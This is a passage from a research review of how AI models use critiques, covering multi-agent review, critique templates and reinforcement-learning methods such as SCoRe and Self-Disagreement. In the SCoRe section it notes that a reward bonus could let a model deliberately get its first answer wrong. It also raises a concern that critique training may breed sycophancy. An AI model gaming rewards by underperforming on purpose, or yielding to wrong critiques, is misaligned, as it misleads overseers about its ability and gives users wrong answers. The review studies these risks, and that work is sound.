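These findings are all based on what authors said they would do. Authors who want their paper accepted have good reason to promise changes, and deferring a change to "future work" can be a polite way to refuse it. Mun and colleagues did not check whether the revised papers included the promised changes, or test whether an AI reviser acts on GoodPoint's comments more often.

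### Filtering comments through discussion

Reviewers can also discard weak comments before the reviser sees them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, built a system in which six AI reviewers with different roles, such as academic expert and industry manager, write up to three comments each. Every reviewer then assesses the others' comments, and a comment that at least three of the other five oppose is dropped. The authors of the remaining comments can keep, revise or withdraw them before a vote:

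score = Σ authority of the reviewer × relevance of the role × vote

Each vote is +1 or −1, and reviewers don't vote on their own comments. Comments that score zero or less are dropped. A separate agent merges the rest into a short report.

AI systems wrote 40 papers from supplied ideas and experiment logs, then revised them. The discussion system gave them about 4 comments per paper, compared with 15 to 18 from a single review by GLM-5.2, which also played all six roles in the discussion. Judge models preferred the papers revised after the discussion to the originals in 87.5% to 97.5% of cases, the highest rates in the study.

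That measures how often a paper improved, not how much. Comparing the two revised versions directly is more informative, and the results depend on which system wrote and revised the paper.

| Writing system | Judge | Single review better | Tie | Discussion better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
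| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

Four comments can therefore help about as much as fifteen, which is useful when each requested change takes computing time or risks breaking something. The experiment doesn't show that a short list is better in itself, because the discussion system also looked up outside papers, patents and code. The discussion doesn't explain the short list either, because a version without it produced 4.4 or 4.5 comments per paper.

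Three human raters preferred the papers revised after discussion, but they judged only six papers, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.087, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) reached a less favourable result with a stronger design. The preregistered study covered 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The papers' authors ranked three AI reports on their own work by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from multi-agent debate systems that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. All three reports had the same template and length, and the authors did not know which system had produced each one.

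The authors preferred the single pass to both debate systems, by 0.66 ranks over the first (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 over the second (0.16 to 0.95). The second used about thirty times as many tokens.

Gemini, as a judge, would have ranked that expensive system first. AI judges also nearly always placed the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered their report usually placed it first. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Zhou and colleagues, which rely mainly on AI judges. But the economists were rating reports on finished papers, and an AI reviser might not act on a report that authors find useful.

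### Turning a vague comment into a structured item

Suppose the invented cycling report says on page 3 that cycling has become more dangerous because yearly injuries rose from 300 in 2022 to 330 in 2024. A reviewer writes, "The safety section needs more rigour." The reviewer has noticed a real problem, but the reviser would have to find it again. The table shows the comment rewritten as an item with six fields, and the last column gives the evidence that each field helps an AI reviser.

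| Field | Structured item | Direct evidence with AI revisers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Page 3: "Cycling has become more dangerous" | Yes. Quoting the code helped in Lamberti's long files |
| Defect | The draft infers risk from the number of injuries and ignores the growth in trips | Weak. Naming the fault without a remedy barely helped in Ray and Goyal's games |
| Evidence | Injuries rose 10%, but daily trips rose 20%, from 50,000 to 60,000, so injuries per trip fell by about 8% | None that isolates it |
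| Required change | Say that injuries rose but the risk per trip fell, here and in the summary | Yes. Valid alternatives gave most of the gain in Ray and Goyal's games |
| Must stay unchanged | The injury figures, their source and the rest of page 3 | Partial. Edit plans that told agents to leave the rest alone roughly halved the break rate after content feedback |
| Test of completion | Both passages give the fall in risk per trip, neither calls cycling more dangerous, and the figures 300 and 330 are still there | Partial. Seeing the grading checklist greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in RefineBench |

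The 8% comes from dividing the two growth factors (1.10 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.92). The template combines separate findings, and no experiment has tested all six fields together. The evidence for location and required change comes from code and games, so it may not fully apply to prose.

The word "required" matters if another agent will summarise the item, because restoring the instruction to stop had a much larger effect in the handoff experiments than restoring the problem. The template has no field for acknowledging the critique because requiring the reviser to do so made Yang and colleagues' pipeline worse. The six points would work equally well as a short paragraph, since Ray and Goyal found no gain in success from named fields, though fields are easier for a program to store and check.

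A reviewer that isn't sure what to put in a field should leave it blank. The models in Lamberti's study followed comments that pointed to the wrong code, so a guessed location can be worse than none. The test of completion also needs a backup that the reviser doesn't see. In a small programming experiment by Ray and Goyal, one of 15 programs passed the visible check but failed the hidden ones. The model never received feedback on the error because the program had passed the visible check.

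## Can models be trained to make better use of critique?

Instead of rewriting the critique, developers can train the model. Studies of this kind pursue three different aims, although they often describe all of them as learning from feedback:

- The reviewer learns to write critiques that lead to repairs.
- The reviser learns to act on the critiques it receives.
- A model learns from critiques during training so that it no longer needs them afterwards.

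Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, an agent that makes fewer mistakes after training may be no better at using a review.

Most of the methods use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Teaching a reviewer which critiques work

GoodPoint learned from comments that authors had accepted. A more direct test of a critique is whether the next attempt is correct. In *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, Yuan and Xie (2025) used this test to train two models together, an actor that solves mathematics problems and a critic that comments on its answers. They call their method Direct Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (DPSDP).

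The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the actor, as it was before training, revises the draft in response to each. Then:

value of a critique = share of the resulting revisions that are correct

If three in four revisions are right after critique A and one in four after critique B, training makes A more likely relative to B. A false alarm that makes the actor abandon a right answer scores badly by the same rule. The actor is trained similarly, on pairs of better and worse answers. Scoring critiques by the revisions that follow can't distinguish a critic that explains the error from one that solves the problem and hands over the answer.

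On MATH-500, the Ministral-based actor's first answers were right 58.2% of the time, and a majority vote over five successive answers was right 63.2%. The gains were smaller with Llama 3.1 (2.6 points) and Qwen2.5 (1.6 points). Voting over several answers usually raises accuracy even without critique, so the critiques account for only part of these gains. The agents did worse with the full history of attempts in the prompt than with only the latest answer and its critique. Yuan and Xie attribute this to the longer prompts being unlike those used in training.

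Developers often train a reviewer on critiques written by one strong model, and the reviewer then learns that model's errors too. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with MultiCritique, a method that collects critiques from several models, assesses them in detail and merges the good ones into training examples. A second stage checks how much each critique contributed to a revision, then trains the reviewer on pairs of better and worse critiques.

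The resulting 7-billion-parameter reviewer beat other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and came close to 70-billion-parameter models and GPT-4 on two critique benchmarks. This is encouraging, but in the writing experiments described earlier, larger reviewers' critiques were also rated higher and still hardly improved the revisions.

### What should a reviser be rewarded for?

As before, *x* is the task, *y*₀ the first attempt, *c*₀ the critique and *y*₁ the second attempt. If *R* is the score of an attempt and E is the average over many tasks, the reviser's objective is:

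*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*₁)], where *y*₁ = Reviser(*x*, *y*₀, *c*₀)

The same model usually writes the first attempt too, so training can raise *J* in several ways. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems at the first attempt and training raises its final score to 80. The table uses invented figures to show three things the model might have learned. Its last column assumes that a model that relies on critiques gains nothing from a critique of a different problem.

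| What the model learned | Right at first | Repaired at the second attempt | Final score | Final score with critiques of other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To use critiques | 50 | 30 of 50 | 80 | 50 |
| To answer better the first time | 75 | 5 of 25 | 80 | 75 |
| To ignore the critique and try another method | 50 | 30 of 50 | 80 | 80 |

A reward for the final score doesn't distinguish between the three models, so training on it doesn't favor the first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the common practice of training on the sum of the scores from all attempts. A developer could replace every critique with meaningless text and still train on that objective, so the model may learn to ignore critiques.

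Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring first attempts separately, removing the critiques, or swapping them for irrelevant or wrong ones. They can check whether the skill generalizes by testing with new reviewers and new tasks.

### SCoRe and RLEF

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of the second case. Its method, SCoRe, trains a model to revise its own answers when given only a standard instruction that its solution might contain an error. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the difference between them did not, because the model had learned to give a good first answer and leave it unchanged.

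SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on its first attempt to 64.4% on its second. Most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which revision made a right answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, the share corrected nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

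Kumar and colleagues suggest setting α above 1. A wrong answer followed by a right one then gets a total reward of 1 + α, more than the 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. There is no sign of this in mathematics, where first answers improved.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models to use external feedback. The models had up to three attempts at each competitive programming problem, with the results of any failed public tests added to the prompt. The reward was +1 if the final program passed every test, including hidden ones, and −1 if it failed any. Rewarding the final result doesn't show what the models learned, but the researchers also trained versions without the feedback for comparison.

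| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Problems solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| One attempt per problem | 10.9% |
| Three attempts, told only to try again | 10.9% |
| Three attempts with test results (RLEF) | 16.0% |

The third row is an imperfect control, because that version had to keep revising programs that had already passed the public tests and may have broken some of them. A second check supports the same conclusion. When Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models test results from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer errors, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. The models had learned to use the feedback, but they had also learned to try more varied programs, which helps whatever the feedback contains.

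The larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 27.5% to 40.1%, and both models also did better on two easier sets of programming problems outside the training data. Test results are nearly always accurate, but later work uses feedback in ordinary language, which can be wrong.

### Training with a well-informed teacher

Google DeepMind's *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a way to train the student as well as test it. The teacher can be the same model as the student, as long as it also has the solution. The student gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise.

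The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics alone. It nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems when both received feedback. The next table shows how well the training transferred to other subjects, again with feedback from a teacher.

| Task | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
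| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain was about 7 points, and two thirds of it came from the language puzzles. Training on single attempts at mathematics problems had almost no effect on these tasks, so better mathematics alone does not explain the gain. In a similar experiment with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, both kinds of training improved first attempts equally, but only the model trained with feedback increased its lead over the original model with each round.

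These comparisons rule out the second case in the invented example but not the third, because a model that had only learned to stop repeating itself would also gain from extra turns. In one published example, the untrained model gave the same wrong answer to a differential equation three times, while the trained model followed the teacher's hints to the right answer. That looks like real use of critique, but giving the model unrelated hints would be a better test than a single transcript. Training also raised the model's average score on ten tasks with no teacher, including mazes and word games, from 46.9% to 51.7%, so part of what it learned was not about critique.

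*MulFeRL* (2026), another method of training with verbal feedback, also did worse when the researchers removed the feedback turns, and when they supplied the same feedback as plain text instead of in fixed slots. Ray and Goyal found no such benefit from named fields in an untrained model's prompt, so a consistent format may matter more during training.

The DeepMind teacher always knew the solution, so accepting its criticism was always sensible during training. The researchers ask whether this could encourage sycophancy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern that models trained directly on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too.

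### Training on objections that may be wrong

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to judge objections before acting on them. The model answers a question. In a separate prompt, and without access to the correct answer, it then argues against its own answer, even if the answer looks right. Finally it rules on whether the objection's answer is correct and commits to a final answer of its own. Leaving out formatting penalties, the reward is:

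reward = first answer right + final answer right + 0.4 × ruling right − 0.5 × right answer abandoned − 0.5 × valid objection refused

Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, except that a correct final answer counts double when both the first answer and the objection were wrong. The model gets no reward for the objection itself, so it has no incentive to write weak ones.

To find out what the training had changed, Abbasloo and Cheng put 327 questions to each model, with objections from 17 sources. They sorted the cases by whether the model's first answer, the objection's answer, both or neither was right, and split the change in final accuracy into two parts:

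change = effect of facing easier cases + effect of deciding better in the same cases

A model with better first answers faces easier cases. Only the second part measures how the model responds to an objection. The figures are in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: easier cases | Qwen3-8B: better decisions | Gemma-2 9B: easier cases | Gemma-2 9B: better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for first answer only | +1.0 | −1.3 | +1.4 | −2.5 |
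| SCoRe | +0.9 | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Self-Disagreement (the new method) | +1.3 | +11.1 | +0.5 | +14.8 |

SCoRe did not improve decisions here, which is understandable because it never exposes the model to an opposing argument.

This study has the best controls of the group. When Qwen trained on challenges that did not depend on its answer, its average gain across nine public benchmarks was 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. So roughly half of the gain came from the content of the objections and the reward for judging that content. The trained models also did better against almost all of the 15 models that had played no part in training. In another test, every version received the same first answers and the same objections, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. Self-Disagreement scored 6 to 14 points higher than the untrained model, and no other method gained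 more than 1.4 points.

The trained models keep their right answers much more often, but they also accept fewer valid objections, which is a serious drawback in a review loop.

| Case | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-2 9B before | Gemma-2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, objection wrong: final answer right | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Model wrong, objection right: final answer right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

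Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the objections are right. If *P* is the share of these cases in which the objection is right, the trained and untrained Qwen do equally well when:

84.1*P* + 53.3(1 − *P*) = 53.3*P* + 88.9(1 − *P*), so *P* ≈ 0.54

The untrained model would do better above 54%, or above 63% for Gemma. A developer with a reliable reviewer could therefore make the loop worse by training the reviser this way, at least with these reward weights.

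Training made Gemma better at choosing which answers to keep, not just less likely to change them. When Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answer until it changed its answer as rarely as the trained one, it still scored 4.4 to 7.5 points lower. However, the objections in these tests came with a rival answer, and a critique that only points out a faulty step may be harder to judge.

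### Training an agent to explain its mistakes

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used critiques only during training, so the study tests the third aim. Some agents served customers of an airline and a retailer under strict company policies in the τ²-Bench benchmark. Others bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

First, each agent attempted every training task 16 times. A reviewer, Gemma 4 31B, then judged each step of these attempts, such as a database change, a search or a message to the customer. The reviewer had information that the agent lacked. For customer service tasks, this included the correct actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden scenario. For shopping tasks, it was the target product and its required features.

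The reviewer's instructions were to approve a step when in doubt. For each mistake, it wrote one sentence in the agent's voice, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", and then the exact action to take instead. In WebShop, it had to justify its criticism using what the agent could see on the screen.

Each judged step then became a training example. The model sees the text before the arrow and learns to write the text after it:

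correct step: history → the agent's own action

mistaken step: history + mistaken action + flag → critique + corrected action

The flag is a fixed message telling the agent that its last action was a mistake. Correct steps counted for a tenth as much as mistaken ones, but leaving them out altogether lowered one agent's success rate by 7 points.

The usual alternative, *action distillation*, deletes the mistake and trains the agent to take the corrected action instead. Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods using the same practice runs and reviewer judgments. They also tested versions that kept the mistake and the flag but taught only the correction or only the critique. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each agent completed.

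| Task and agent | Before training | Action distillation | Correction only | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
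| Shop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Shop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Training on both the critique and the correction beat action distillation in all eight rows, by 8.4 points on average, or 5.6 without Nemotron's 27-point gain on the shopping tasks. Several differences are only one to three points, which means little with 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping tasks, but a gain in every row is good evidence that the critiques helped.

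More surprisingly, critiques without corrections worked better than corrections without critiques in every row. This is probably because a critique gives the agent a rule it can reuse. "Select the requested colour before buying" applies to many products, while the corrected action is a click on one particular button. The critique also often makes the right action obvious.

Without the reviewer's extra information, success fell by 7.5 points on average across the three smaller agents, and the two small Gemma agents did worse than they did with action distillation based on fully informed corrections. Yen and colleagues found a similar gap between reviewers with and without the marking scheme. Gemma 4 31B could improve from critiques of its own work, but it also had the extra information when it wrote them.

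Training agents to copy the reviewer's own successful runs was less reliable than training them on critiques. In customer service, it worked slightly better for the two small Gemma agents but worse for Nemotron. In the shop, it lowered the three smaller agents' success rates to between 15% and 19%, because they tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns without buying anything. A second round of critique training helped every agent in the shop, but in customer service Gemma 4 31B fell from 69.4% to 65.4%.

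Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the trained agents respond better to a real reviewer. They also had no version with shuffled critiques. Adding a critique makes each training example longer, which could itself account for some of the gain. Shuffling would show how much of the gain depends on matching each critique to its mistake.

### Learning to answer as if the critique had already arrived

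Song and colleagues, whose objection to the usual reward came up earlier, also wanted better first attempts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Their first method, *self-distillation*, has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer straight away, without seeing the critique. Each revision receives the following credit:

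credit = score of the revision − average score of the first attempts

The choice of average affects what the model learns. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four revisions are. If the average revision score is subtracted from each revision's score, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from four correct revisions. If the average first-attempt score is subtracted instead, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

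The second method, *feedback modelling*, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critique of its answer. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, without any critique.

| Training | Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| One attempt per problem | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Two attempts with a critique between them | 35.2% | 52.3% |
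| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 56.7% |

On these tasks, training with a critique and a second attempt improved first attempts no more than training on single attempts did. This is further evidence that the second and third aims need different training. The two new methods helped greatly on the logic puzzles but only modestly on mathematics. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

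Predicting critiques also helped in the DeepMind study. A student that had learned to predict its teacher's feedback could later criticise and revise its own work, and it did better this way than a student receiving feedback from a teacher that had the solution. Together with the results from *Beyond Corrected Actions*, this suggests that learning to write critiques is useful even if nobody reads them.

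*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) includes the shuffled control that these studies lack. It treats a user's next message as feedback on what the agent has just done. Using these reactions in training raised average success by 4.7 points over training on outcomes alone. Attaching each reaction to the wrong turn, or assigning reactions at random, erased the gain. Each version was trained only once, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.
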